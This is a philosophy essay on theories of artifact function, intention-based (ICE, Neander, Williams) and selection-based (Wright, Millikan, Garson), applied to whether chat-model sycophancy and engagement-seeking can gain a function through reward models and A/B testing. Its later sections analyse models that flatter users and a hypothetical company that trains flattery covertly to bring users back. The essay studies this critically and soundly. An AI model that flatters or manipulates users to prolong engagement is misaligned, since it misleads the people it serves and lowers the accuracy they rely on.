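# Intended and selected functions of artifacts and AI model traits

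## Function, accident and malfunction

The function of an artifact is what it is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. A corkscrew is for drawing corks, though it can also scratch a table or weigh down a letter. Philosophers disagree about what determines a thing's function. Some point to the designer's intention, some to the past effects that led people to keep making things like it, and some to its current role in a larger system. A corkscrew has the same function on all three accounts, but some other things do not.

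Kleenex tissues, for example, were first sold for wiping off cold cream. According to Kimberly-Clark's *Disposable facial tissues story*, the American paper company came out of the First World War with a surplus of Cellucotton, a wadding of processed wood pulp that it had promoted as a surgical dressing and tried out as a gas-mask filter. In 1924 it introduced a smooth, thin version as a cold-cream remover and advertised it with the names of film stars. PBS Wisconsin reports that sales were flat, and that the company learned from consumers that two-thirds of them were using the tissue as a disposable handkerchief. In 1930, after receiving many letters praising this use, Kimberly-Clark changed its advertising to match, and sales doubled within a year. The disposable handkerchief became the firm's most reliable profit maker, according to the publisher's summary of Heinrich and Batchelor's company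 history, *Kotex, Kleenex, Huggies*.

The handkerchief use soon followed the intended one, and the boundary between them is unclear. Kimberly-Clark's head of research, who had hay fever, used the tissues as handkerchiefs in the 1920s, and the Kleenex brand history dates the company's first proposal of "absorbent kerchiefs" to 1927. Runny noses are the most likely explanation for why the tissue stayed on the market, given the two-thirds figure and the doubled sales, but these accounts don't prove it. The new campaign also addressed men and children for the first time and might have sold more tissues for that reason alone. Still, someone who asked in 1926 what a Kleenex was for could have had two defensible answers. Its intended function, the effect its designers meant people to use it for, was removing cold cream. If sales of tissues as handkerchiefs kept the factory making them, then catching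 sneezes was becoming a selected function, the past effect that explains why items of a type were kept or copied.

The general question is which of these answers is right, or whether both are. Developers of AI chat models mean them to be useful and accurate, but they choose between versions partly by what people like, and people may like a model that agrees with them or keeps the conversation going. The more specific question is whether agreeableness (a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user) or engagement-seeking (behaviour that prolongs use or brings users back) could come to have a selected function that no developer intended.

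### What a function claim adds

An artifact has many effects, but only some of them are its functions. A laptop fan cools the processor, hums, gathers dust and draws current, and only the cooling is its function. The example of the hum comes from the philosopher Marc Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, which pairs it with the noise of the heart. Another example, which goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright, is a steel belt buckle that stops a bullet. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, imagines an archaeologist who knows only that a buckle once saved someone this way, and so wrongly classifies it as a bullet stopper. Stopping bullets is not the buckle's function, even though the wearer valued the stopped bullet far more than having their trousers held up. How often an artifact has an effect doesn't determine its function either. Eaton cites a survey in which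 three of every ten paper clips went missing and only one in ten ever held papers together, yet holding papers together is their function.

A function also sets a standard that the item can fail to meet. Eaton observes that a spoon with a hole in it is a poor spoon but still a perfectly good pot scrubber. A pebble cannot carry soup either, but only the spoon is supposed to. A list of effects leaves out this difference, since both items lack the effect of carrying soup. Philosophers call what an item ought to do in this sense its proper function, a term that Ruth Millikan coined in the 1980s. Millikan (2021) explains in *Biofunctions* that a deaf ear still has the proper function of enabling hearing. Clouds, by contrast, produce the rain that refills lakes and rivers, but a cloud that produces no rain has not malfunctioned.

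Millikan points out that a device can fail without being defective, because the conditions that helped its predecessors to work are missing. In her description, a washing machine depends on many such conditions, including a level floor, ordinary gravity, the right voltage and clothes that haven't been soaked in tar. A machine in good order won't wash clothes in a house without electricity, but it doesn't need repair.

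The philosopher Christopher Boorse holds that a broken artifact has no function until someone repairs it. Eaton replies that this view makes repair hard to understand, because to repair a thing is to restore its ability to do what it is for. Her reply seems right, and it applies with more force to an item that leaves the factory defective and has never worked. Sullivan-Bissett, writing about theories that use biological function to explain the content of thoughts, also expects an account of function to allow for malfunction.

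Millikan calls proper function "normative" but adds that normative terms need not be evaluative; they can mark any measure from which actual things may depart. The standard a function sets is therefore not a moral one. A thumbscrew that causes no pain is defective, but that defect doesn't make the world worse. The standard is not an average either, since most shotgun pellets hit nothing even though their function is to hit the target. If flattery in a chat model turned out to have the function of bringing users back, a version whose flattery drove users away would be failing by that measure, but nothing would follow about whether the model should flatter.

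Finally, function helps to explain why a thing is there. Eaton borrows two questions from the art historian Michael Baxandall: why does the object exist at all, and why in this form? A computer contains a fan, and the fan's blades have a certain pitch, partly because fans cool. This explanation seems to put the cause after its effect, since the fan cools only after it is built. The designer David Pye concluded that function "will not square with physics". The usual solution is to identify an earlier cause. On intention theories, this is an engineer's expectation that the fan would cool; on selection theories, it is the cooling that older fans did, which gave manufacturers a reason to keep building them. On either view, stopping bullets is an accident in a belt buckle, since nobody designed buckles for that purpose or kept producing them because of it.

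### Types, single items and parts

Function claims are mostly about types (classes of things) and only by extension about tokens (the individual items in a class). Eaton has a fork that she uses only for scraping burnt food off pans, but it is still an implement for carrying food to the mouth, because that is what forks are for. The fire extinguisher in her kitchen has never put out a fire, but it too has its function through its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* notes that people throughout material culture use things for purposes other than their proper function, such as putting plates under flowerpots, while such uses are relatively rare in biology.

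Eaton concedes that moving from the item to the type does not by itself settle what gives the type its function. The move does help to sort the evidence. When a research director with hay fever sneezed into a tissue, he was putting single items to a private use, and the function of Kleenex did not change. When two-thirds of customers shared that use and the company fitted its advertising to it, that was evidence that the type's function had changed, though no exact number of users marks the point of change.

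The parts and features of an artifact can also have different functions from the whole. In 1929 Kimberly-Clark introduced a box of interfolded tissues, in which pulling out one tissue brings up the next. The folding is for dispensing tissues, and it worked equally well whether people used them to remove make-up or for colds. Biologists often ask what a pigeon's wings or beak are for, but seldom what the pigeon is for. With chat models, too, the interesting question is what their features are for. A model may be for answering questions and drafting text, while its tendency to praise the user may have a different function or none.

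### Tests for a theory of function

Artiga requires any theory of artifact function to separate function from accident, to allow for malfunction and to give functions some explanatory value. He adds two requirements specific to artifacts.

The first object of a new kind can have a function, which is awkward for theories that derive function from a history of copying. In Artiga's example, the first zipper that Gideon Sundback made was already for joining two edges of cloth, although no earlier zipper had done so. If a prototype also fails to work, as many do, it contributes nothing useful to a larger system, so theories based on present contributions can't give it a function either. The designer's intention is then the obvious remaining source, and some theorists who otherwise exclude intention appeal to it here. Others accept that a failed prototype has no function.

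A theory must also allow for phantom functions, which people ascribe to a type of artifact although no item of that type can perform them. The nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for protection against the evil eye, which does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fertility talismans as a similar case. Artiga also mentions bug zappers, which people buy to reduce the number of mosquitoes but which, on some evidence, may increase it. Phantom functions are a problem for selection theories, which normally require past success, because an amulet has had none of the relevant kind. Denying that such items have any function is harder to defend than it was for the prototype, because amulets and useless remedies are common and people keep reproducing them for a purpose, whereas failed prototypes are soon forgotten.

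Artiga admits that none of these tests has escaped criticism. He reports that the philosopher Beth Preston is drawn to phantom functions but gives them up because she thinks no account can satisfy every requirement at once. Millikan is more skeptical. She regards argument over the one correct analysis of "function" as pointless and offers "proper function" as a technical term, to be judged by its usefulness. Anyone who shares her view will care less about what people would ordinarily say of an amulet. But even a technical term is of little use unless it distinguishes function from accident and makes sense of failure. Those two requirements, together with explanation, deserve more weight than novelty and phantom functions, which depend more on intuition about particular cases.

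### How developers make a chat model

A chat model is a program that replies to written messages using a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network in several stages, rather than writing the replies or rules for them.

In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts which piece of a word comes next in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting network can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions. To give it one, the developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations that show the kind of reply they want.

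Reinforcement learning from human ratings comes next. Human raters see two or more candidate replies to the same message and mark which they prefer. ("Candidate" here means any one of several versions, whether of a reply, a model or a design, from which some are kept or copied.) People cannot rate the millions of replies that training requires, so the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each reply a score *r*. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

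1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point for A gives about 73 per cent. The chat model then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. From this stage on, the chat model learns from the reward model's estimate of what raters like. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model can learn that preference whether or not anyone intended it. Rewards can also come from other sources, such as ratings by other AI models and, for mathematics and code, automatic checks of the answer.

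Before release, a company often has several finished candidates and may compare them in an A/B test. It randomly assigns each user one of two versions, then compares the two groups on measures such as users' ratings or the return rate, the share of users who come back within a stated time. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is due to the versions themselves. The company releases one candidate, and later models may build on its parameters, training data or reward model. It is a further question whether any of these steps is the kind of selection that gives a thing a function.

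A trait of a model is a measurable tendency across many prompts, the texts that users or testers give it. One gushing reply about a bad poem does not establish a trait. To measure agreeableness, a tester might put 1,000 factual questions to a model twice, once plainly and once after the user has stated a wrong answer. If the model is right 900 times in the first condition and 700 times in the second, the drop of 20 percentage points is a measure of sycophancy, the usual name for agreeableness that reduces accuracy or harms the user's interests. Another set of questions might give a different figure, so a claim about a trait has to include the prompts used to measure it. "Engagement-seeking" is also a name for a pattern in behaviour, and does not by itself imply that the model has the goal of holding anyone's attention.

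A mechanic can take a tyre off a bicycle, but a trait like agreeableness has no component of its own in a model. It depends on the same parameters as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so an adjustment that improves one tendency can shift several others.

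## Intended function

On the designer-intention theory of function, an item has the function F if an agent designs, makes or uses it in order to F. In 1926, Kimberly-Clark intended the Kleenex for removing cold cream, so on this theory that was its function. An item needs no history to have a function, and in the simplest version of the theory it doesn't need to succeed at F either. Because the definition includes users, when the head of research pulled a tissue from the box during an attack of hay fever, that tissue was for sneezing into, at least on that occasion.

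### Whose intention counts

Intention theorists differ over whose intention gives a thing its function and how well the thing must fulfill that intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander thinks a designer need only expect or hope that the artifact will do what is wanted, and choose it for that reason. A person who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe therefore immediately gives the heel the function of hammering, whereas birds' wings owe their function to a long history of natural selection.

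John Searle calls functions that depend on people's purposes "agentive", and those of hearts and wings "non-agentive". Some agentive functions, which he calls status functions, depend little on an object's physical structure. They require collective acceptance, so a designer can't give an object a status function just by intending it to have one. For example, a gold ingot and a bitcoin can both be money because people accept them as money.

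Lynne Rudder Baker holds that a stop sign exists only if someone who understands what stop signs are for, and knows how to make one, intends to make one and reasonably succeeds. A cosmic ray that turned a piece of scrap metal red with white lettering would not have produced a stop sign. Juvshik's *Function Essentialism about Artifacts* quotes her claims that the intentions of the "designer and/or producer" determine an artifact's proper function, and that the artifact has this function essentially. Juvshik objects that an artist can make a work and intend it to be for nothing. That is a problem for the claim that every artifact has a function, but not for the claim that functions come from intentions, because a work that nobody intends a use for would have no function.

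Function is only one part of Amie Thomasson's theory of what makes something a spoon or a chair. An object belongs to an artifact kind only if its maker intended to make something of that kind and largely succeeded, and the maker's idea of the kind must largely match that of earlier makers. The idea can include the object's shape or how people should treat it. For example, people use both sponges and paper towels to wipe up spills, but they normally rinse the sponge and throw away the towel. The maker of the first item of a new kind has no earlier makers to match. *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki 2023) explains that Thomasson thinks this person stipulates what the kind is, and can no more be mistaken about it than parents can be mistaken about the name they give their child.

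Neander's undemanding version makes it hard to distinguish proper functions from passing uses. If hammering with a shoe gives it a function in the same way that designing it for walking does, it is unclear why the shoe is supposed to be good for walking but need not be good for hammering. An intention theorist needs to find a difference between the two intentions.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

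In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) look for that difference in the plans to which intentions belong. A use plan is a series of considered actions, including handling objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes pouring water into the pot and filling a filter with grounds, so it is a use plan for both the percolator and the grounds. Designing mainly means constructing such a plan and communicating it to others. Designers often describe a new object as well, but they don't have to.

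Their theory is called ICE, for intention, causal role and evolution. It defines when a person may justifiably ascribe a function to an item, relative to a use plan and to a body of evidence called an account. A person *a* justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ to an item *x* as its function, relative to a plan *p* and an account *A*, if and only if:

- I: *a* believes that *x* has the capacity to φ, and that *p* leads to its goals partly because of this capacity;
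- C: *a* can justify these beliefs on the basis of *A*;
- E: *a* has communicated *p* and testified to these beliefs, or has received *p* along with testimony that the designer holds them.

The account can be modest. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, says that a new user may rely on someone's word or the writing on the package, while an engineer will typically have scientific explanations and prototype tests. "Evolution" here means only that people pass the plan on, from designer to user and from one user to the next. The 2004 wording of condition E, which De Ridder quotes, also required the designers to have intentionally selected the item for the capacity in question.

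The conditions distinguish an object's functions from its side effects. A car transports people, pollutes the air and makes noise, and its makers may know all this. But only transport helps achieve the plan's goal, so only transport is a function. An object can also have different functions under different plans. Aspirin is a painkiller for someone who takes an occasional high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day to prevent clots.

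Houkes and Vermaas count a use as proper when it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, typically because acknowledged designers constructed and communicated it. A screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, although people sometimes open paint cans with one. On this account, the Kleenex customers with colds first had a use plan of their own, which the company was communicating in its advertising by 1930.

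The theory needs a small change to account for malfunction. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from his telephone. Until he finds out, he justifiably believes that the telephone can carry his voice, so he can still ascribe its usual function to it. Once he finds out, he no longer believes this, and condition I fails. He therefore amends the condition to require the person to believe that the item has the capacity or should have it, given what its designers communicated or what it could have done without the interference.

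### Prototypes and phantom functions

Intention theories can account for prototypes with little difficulty, because an intention to make something can exist before the thing does. Koslicki describes an inventor whose first can-opener is no better at opening cans than a screwdriver. An intention theorist can still say that it fails at its function, because the inventor made it to open cans. The simple version of the theory accounts for phantom functions just as easily. People make nazars to ward off the evil eye, and the definition doesn't require the evil eye to exist.

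But the simple version allows too many functions. De Ridder considers a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If the designer's intention were enough, the result would have the function of travelling in space. Condition C rules this out, since no reasonable account supports the belief that matchsticks could make a spacecraft.

But condition C also makes some phantom functions harder to accept. The ICE theory works best when the designers were reasonable but wrong. Old racing cars had tapered tails, which people thought made them more aerodynamic until the theory of drag behind the design proved false. If the engineers had good grounds for that theory, they could justifiably say that the tail was for reducing drag. The nazar is a more doubtful case. Its wearer may have the word of a seller or a grandparent, and testimony can be enough for an ordinary user, but it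 is hard to see what justified the first maker. A defender of the ICE theory could accept this and say that the wearers sincerely ascribe a function to the amulet without being entitled to. The theory excludes the matchstick spacecraft, but it then accounts for phantom functions less easily than the simple version does.

### Unnoticed effects, mistaken makers and unexpected users

People can intend only the effects they have in mind. Koslicki mentions a trail that appears because many walkers independently choose the same path. Nobody designed the trail, but an intention theorist can appeal to the intentions of walkers who now follow it to get somewhere. The theorist can't give this answer for an effect that nobody has noticed, even if it keeps a practice going (a latent function), and has to call that effect a cause rather than a function. This is consistent, but the theorist can then no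 longer rely on functions to explain why such practices exist, and explaining why things are there was part of what functions were supposed to do.

Makers can also be wrong about what their invention will turn out to be. Koslicki asks us to suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing. She takes the example from Carrara and Vermaas, who suggest that it is historically accurate. If Bell's intention determines what telephones are, every telephone made since as the same type of device has been a hearing aid. Hilary Kornblith makes a similar point about carabiners, the metal clips that climbers use. Even if their first maker had intended a different use, he could not overrule all the later users merely because he made the first one.

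Koslicki considers several replies. One describes Bell's intention more generally, as turning sound into electronic signals, but this misdescribes his more specific aim. Another adds the users' function to Bell's, with the odd result that hearing aids and telephones are the same kind of thing. A third counts the intentions of either Bell or the users, but leaves open what happens when they conflict.

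She gives more attention to a proposal by Simon Evnine, who holds that users can become makers through what he calls counter-use, in which people deliberately try to change the norms for using something. If a community starts using a slur in a non-derogatory way and the practice takes hold, the community has created a new word with the old spelling. Similarly, people who used Bell's device for long-distance conversation would have created a second kind of artifact, also called a telephone.

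Evnine's proposal fits the slur better than it fits Kleenex. The customers who blew their noses on tissues sold for removing cold cream were not trying to change a norm. Kimberly-Clark deliberately changed its advertising, but only after the new use had spread. Evnine could say that nose-blowing was not the tissue's function until the company adopted that use. Otherwise he would have to accept that a function can shift without anyone intending it to, which goes against the spirit of an intention theory.

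Koslicki also thinks that makers and users can all be wrong about what an object is. If everyone who makes and wears an amulet believes that it keeps away evil spirits, and there are no such spirits, she suggests that the object might be better classified as jewellery. Her main point is that neither the maker's intention nor the users' practice should settle what kind of thing an object is. This is persuasive about abilities, since believing in an amulet doesn't give it any power, but less persuasive about purposes. The wearers are mistaken in thinking that the amulet works, but it doesn't follow that they are mistaken about why they wear it, so an intention theorist can still say that it is for warding off spirits.

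When designers, producers and users want different things, the theory has no rule of its own for choosing between them. Houkes and Vermaas supply one by giving priority to socially acknowledged plans. That rule is sensible, but it makes the proper function depend on whose intentions other people recognise, as well as on the intentions themselves.

### How an intention can set a standard

Another worry about malfunction is that an intention is a state of someone's mind, and it is not obvious how such a state could set a standard for an object. Koslicki imagines someone who hangs a pen near a window and declares, "Let this be a thermometer!" The pen does not become a defective thermometer, and the person has no grounds for complaint when it doesn't show the temperature.

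De Ridder answers by asking what people are entitled to expect. In his example, his car has started every morning for a year, and one day it doesn't. He can say that it ought to start, and he could have said so on the day he bought it, because he has good reason to think that competent engineers designed and built it to provide transport. The car has also regularly lulled a child to sleep. If one day the child stays awake, he may say that the car ought to have worked, but this "ought" is weaker because it rests on past experience alone. Buyers can generally trust designers to know how their products work and to describe them truthfully, and they have legal claims against designers who fail them.

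This explains the case of the pen, since the pen's owner has no competent designer to rely on. It also suggests that the original worry rests on too strict a demand. Studying a guitar will show that it can play music and that it can smash a loudspeaker, but not which of these it is for. De Ridder concludes that a proper function always depends on something outside the object, such as its designers, its users or its history. On a theory that appeals to selection, the standard also lies outside the object.

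A drawback of the reply is that it makes the standard depend on designers understanding what they have made, and engineers understand a car much better than they understand the inside of a neural network.

### Intentions in an AI laboratory

A chat model has no single designer. Researchers choose the training methods, other staff write instructions for the raters, and managers decide which candidate to release. Other companies may then build the model into their own products, and users bring purposes that none of these people foresaw. Baker's "designer and/or producer" could cover most of them. The ICE theory narrows the choice to the use plan the developers communicated, but this may not narrow it very far. Houkes and Vermaas admit that devices with ever more uses, such as mobile phones, either belong to many definite plans or don't clearly belong to any. The same is true of a chat model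 that will discuss almost anything.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave. An instruction in such a document not to flatter people, or not to prolong conversations for their own sake, would be good evidence that the company did not intend these traits. It would also give users a reason to call the flattery a fault, much as De Ridder can complain about his car.

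Such a passage would not be conclusive evidence of intent. The people who write a specification may not be the people who choose between candidate models, and a company has reasons to publish good intentions whether or not it acts on them. The instructions to raters, the measures in an A/B test and the recorded reasons for a release are closer to the decisions that shaped the model, so they deserve more weight where they conflict with the published text.

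These records still need careful reading, because a team can intend a goal without intending every means that leads to it. Suppose a team releases the candidate with the higher return rate, without realising that people come back to it for the flattery. The team intends people to come back, but it has no beliefs about what flattery contributes, so condition I fails and flattery has no intended function. If the team knows about the flattery and releases the model anyway, whether flattery has an intended function depends on whether knowingly leaving a trait in place counts as intending it.

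Theories of intended function can disagree when the intention is covert. Suppose a company trains its model to flatter people so that they return, but tells the public only that the model is a helpful assistant. On Neander's view, the flattery has the function of bringing people back. On the ICE theory, users can't justifiably ascribe that function, because nobody has told them the plan, but the staff can, relative to a commercial plan they share. Anyone who asks what the flattery is for would therefore have to specify whose plan they mean.

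### Parts that nobody designed

Engineers usually choose the parts of a machine for what they do, but the parts of a neural network acquire their roles in training. The philosopher C. Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because the engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about how those components work. This account of Hurshman's view comes from an opponent, Iwan Williams, in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), an abstract for a meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP 2026). Hurshman's argument fits the ICE theory well, since an engineer who has never heard of a component can't believe that it helps a plan to succeed.

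Williams replies that intentions can give a component a function indirectly. A whole AI system has the "deployment function" of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. A component of the system has the deployment function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

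Williams compares this with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. Williams therefore holds that the minerals had the function of forming them.

The proposal is meant to explain what the internal states of AI models represent, such as whether a pattern of activity in a language model stands for grapefruits or only for the word "grapefruit". Other philosophers have answered this by asking what training selected or stabilised the pattern to do. Williams prefers deployment functions because researchers who study the insides of networks mostly want to predict failures and make models more useful, which requires knowing what a component contributes to the model's present use. This is a good reason for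 those researchers to use the concept, but a weaker reason to think that no other concept of function is needed, since someone who asks why a network contains a component at all will have to look at its training.

The proposal has difficulty explaining malfunction. Williams says a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution to the system's function. But a component has a deployment function only if it contributes, so one that contributes nothing would seem to have no function to fail at. "Characteristic" must therefore refer to something more, perhaps what the component did before or what its counterparts do in other copies of the model. Either would work for a component that used to do its job. A component that has never worked, in the only network of its type, is in much the same position as the failed can-opener prototype, except that no inventor intended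 it to do anything.

If the proposal can cover traits as well as components, an intention theorist can then judge whether flattery has a function by the purpose for which a chatbot is deployed. If a company deploys the chatbot to give accurate answers, and flattery makes them less accurate, flattery has no deployment function relative to that purpose. If the company also deploys the chatbot to keep customers, and flattery does keep them, then flattery has a deployment function although no one designed it or knows about it. A user who opens the chatbot to be cheered up gives it another purpose, which flattery might serve.

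Extending Williams's account to agreeableness is not trivial, because Williams writes about components, and agreeableness is not one. Even then, the trait's function would come from a purpose somebody has for the whole model. Suppose that raters keep preferring agreeable replies, and training keeps reinforcing them, but agreeableness serves no purpose for which anyone deploys or uses the model. On Williams's account, as on the other intention theories, agreeableness would then be a side effect, even if its appeal to raters explained why the model had it.

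## Selected function

According to selection theories, an item's function is the past effect that explains why items of its type still exist, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for traits without a designer, such as hearts and wings. Early versions implied that far too many things have functions.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a short definition that covers organs and tools alike. The function of X is Z if and only if:

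- X is there because it does Z; and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A honeybee has a stinger because stingers protect the colony, and the protection results from the stinger's being there. The second condition, that the effect result from the thing's being there, excludes effects that only explain how the thing arrives. For example, oxygen is in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin, but the binding brings it there rather than resulting from its presence. The function of oxygen in the blood is to release energy from food, which satisfies both conditions.

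Like the laptop fan, a stinger exists because of an effect that earlier ones had. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with stating this clearly in 1970: the stingers of earlier bees protected their colonies, which gave those bees an advantage over bees without stingers. Wright accepted the appeal to past effects but did not include natural selection in his definition. He required only that a thing's past effects help to explain why it, or its type, persists. The philosopher William Wimsatt had also hesitated to include selection. If some stars outlast others, that looks like a kind of selection, yet the parts of stars don't have functions.

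Wright's definition gives a function to anything that helps to perpetuate itself. Christopher Boorse published a counterexample in 1976. A hose in a laboratory leaks a poisonous gas, which knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it. Because the leak persists by knocking out scientists, Wright's definition makes this its function, although the leak is only a hazard. Garson lists similar examples. Obesity makes people less active, which keeps them obese, and a stick pinned against a rock in a stream may create a backwash that holds it in place.

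### Copying and natural selection

In the early 1980s Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently concluded that a trait needs a history of selection, not just persistence, to have a function. Neander defines the proper function of a biological trait as whatever earlier traits of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. On this definition, keeping people inactive is not a function of obesity, because obesity did not spread in place of another trait by keeping them inactive.

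Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a simplified version of a broader definition, which relies on copying. Roughly, an item A has F as a proper function if one of these conditions holds:

1. A originated as a reproduction of earlier items (for example, as a copy of a copy), those items performed F partly because they had the features that A reproduces, and A exists because they performed it.
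2. A originated as the product of an earlier device that had F as its own proper function, and that normally performs F by producing items like A.

The definition is recursive because condition 2 uses the term it helps to define. Any chain of devices that produce other devices must therefore begin with something that satisfies condition 1.

Hearts satisfy condition 1, and so do many words, customs and tools. The condition also explains how something can malfunction. A defective can opener may never open a can, but it is still supposed to, since it is a copy of openers that did and exists because they did.

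Condition 2 covers new items. If a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin may take on a pattern that has never existed before and so isn't a copy of anything. The mechanism that rearranges the pigments in the skin has the function of hiding the animal, which it does by producing patterns. The new pattern therefore has what Millikan calls a derived proper function, which is also to hide the animal. If abnormal conditions make the mechanism produce the wrong colours, the pattern still has this function but can't perform it.

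Boorse's leak satisfies neither condition. It is not a copy of earlier leaks that knocked people out, and nothing with the function of knocking people out produced it.

Millikan accepts an odd consequence of defining function by history alone. If molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood but would not be for pumping blood, because it would have no ancestors and no producer with a function. She defends this by saying that her theory is about what functions are, not what people mean by the word, just as chemists discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79. Thinking that the double's heart is for pumping blood would be a mistake like taking fool's gold for gold. The comparison with gold also answers the objection that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing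 about natural selection, since people could recognise gold long before they knew about atomic numbers.

This reply is more convincing for hearts than for artifacts, because every heart has had ancestors, while inventors sometimes build things that are not copies of anything.

### Selection for and selection of

When selection preserves a useful feature, it usually preserves others along with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" with a child's toy that works as a sieve. The toy contains balls of several sizes and colours, and only the smallest, which happen to be green, can fall through all the holes to the bottom. Shaking the toy produces selection of green balls but selection for small size, because size determines whether a ball fits through the holes. Repainting the balls would not change which ones reach the bottom.

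An effect of a trait is its function only if the trait was selected for that effect. Evolution preserved the heart's thumping along with its pumping, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function.

The same distinction applies to chat models. Suppose a company keeps the candidate model that helps best with programming, and this model also flatters people. If the flattery didn't affect the choice, there was selection of flattery but not selection for it, and the flattery has no selected function. To check this, the company would have to compare candidates that differ in flattery but not in programming, which is much harder than changing a ball's color.

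### Why recent selection matters more than origin

A feature can originate for one reason and remain for another. Eaton gives the example of the Basset Hound's long ears. Breeders wanted a dog that could track small game, and the ears helped trap scent. People in the United States have not hunted with Bassets for a very long time. Breeders still choose dogs with long ears because the ears make them look cute, even though such ears get little air and easily become infected.

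Peter Godfrey-Smith holds that the functions of a trait are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. The main argument for this view is that a function should explain why the trait is there now. Hunting explains how Bassets came to have long ears, but not why breeders still want them. Godfrey-Smith's view also gives a better account of vestigial traits. Some cave fish have remnants of eyes, inherited from ancestors that could see. If origin determined function, these remnants would be malfunctioning eyes. On the recent-history view, they aren't malfunctioning, because seeing is no longer their function.

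"Recent" doesn't mean an exact length of time, and the sensible period depends on how quickly new items replace old ones. It might be thousands of years for a fish and a few years for a brand of tissue.

Traits without recent competitors are harder for this view, because selection requires variants. Even when every animal in a species has the same vital organ, mutations keep producing animals in which it works badly, and those animals leave fewer descendants, so selection still acts on the organ. It is less clear that artifacts always have inferior variants of this kind.

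### Garson's generalized theory

Many selection theorists assumed that only evolution by natural selection can give a trait a function. Garson argues that this is too narrow, using reading as one example. An area in the brain's fusiform gyrus responds especially to words that follow the spelling rules of a person's own language, and neuroscientists tend to think that its function is to recognise such words. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped this area for reading.

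Garson therefore proposes a generalized selected effects theory, in which a trait's function is the activity that historically contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a biological population. "Differential" means that some members of the population reproduced more or lasted longer than others. Retention is the main addition to Millikan's first condition, which requires copying.

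Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, show why he adds it. In a model J. Z. Young proposed in 1964, different synapses initially produce different behaviours at random. When a behaviour succeeds, a signal strengthens the synapse that controls it and weakens or eliminates those that control contrary behaviours. None of these synapses is a copy of another, but some remain at the expense of others because of what they do.

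Millikan could say that synapses have derived functions, which they get from the mechanism that produces them. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but thinks they make research harder. The reading area might come from a mechanism for recognising shapes, one for communicating or one for detecting correlations, and it isn't obvious how to decide between them. On Garson's theory, a researcher can look directly at why some synapses survived and others didn't.

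The theory must still exclude things like the leaking hose. Most synapses that form through activity become stronger when they are active, which makes further activity more likely. If this were enough to give a synapse a function, almost every synapse that forms this way would have one. Garson therefore requires that a synapse be strengthened or kept in preference to another because of what it does.

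He also defines a population by interaction, so its members must affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, whether by competing or cooperating. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but the fate of one rock makes no difference to the others, so the rocks are not a population and their hardness has no function. Boorse's leak fails this test too. It persists because of its effect, but it doesn't belong to a population whose other members it could outlast.

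Garson admits that his definition of a population excludes some cases that biologists would normally call natural selection. One example is two strains of bacteria in a test tube with unlimited food, where one divides faster and becomes more common. The strains don't affect each other, so they are not one population by his definition.

Applying the theory to artifacts may raise a further problem. Suppose that a laboratory has many leaking hoses and one person to repair them. The harmless leaks get repaired, but the poisonous ones remain because they knock the repairer out. While the repairer is unconscious, all the other leaks go unrepaired too. The leaks therefore affect one another's chances of persisting, and some outlast others because of what they do. Garson can still exclude them because his theory covers only biological systems, but a theory of artifacts can't use that defence. The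 example is contrived, but it suggests that requiring interaction is not enough to exclude every hazard of Boorse's kind.

On this theory, a function need not be good for the organism. Garson suggests that drug addiction may involve brain structures that are dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection but functional by the standard of neural selection.

### From breeding to manufacturing

Eaton uses animal breeding to connect organisms and artifacts. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they often plan the changes they want, but some traits still spread because of their effects. Manufacturers and users similarly choose among existing tool designs, reproduce the ones that serve them well and modify the rest.

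The table fork developed in this way. The first forks had two widely spaced tines for carving and serving. Later forks had three and eventually four tines, which are better for carrying certain kinds of food to the mouth. No single inventor gave the fork this function, which on Eaton's account comes from the choices of the many people who kept reproducing forks because they were good for eating with.

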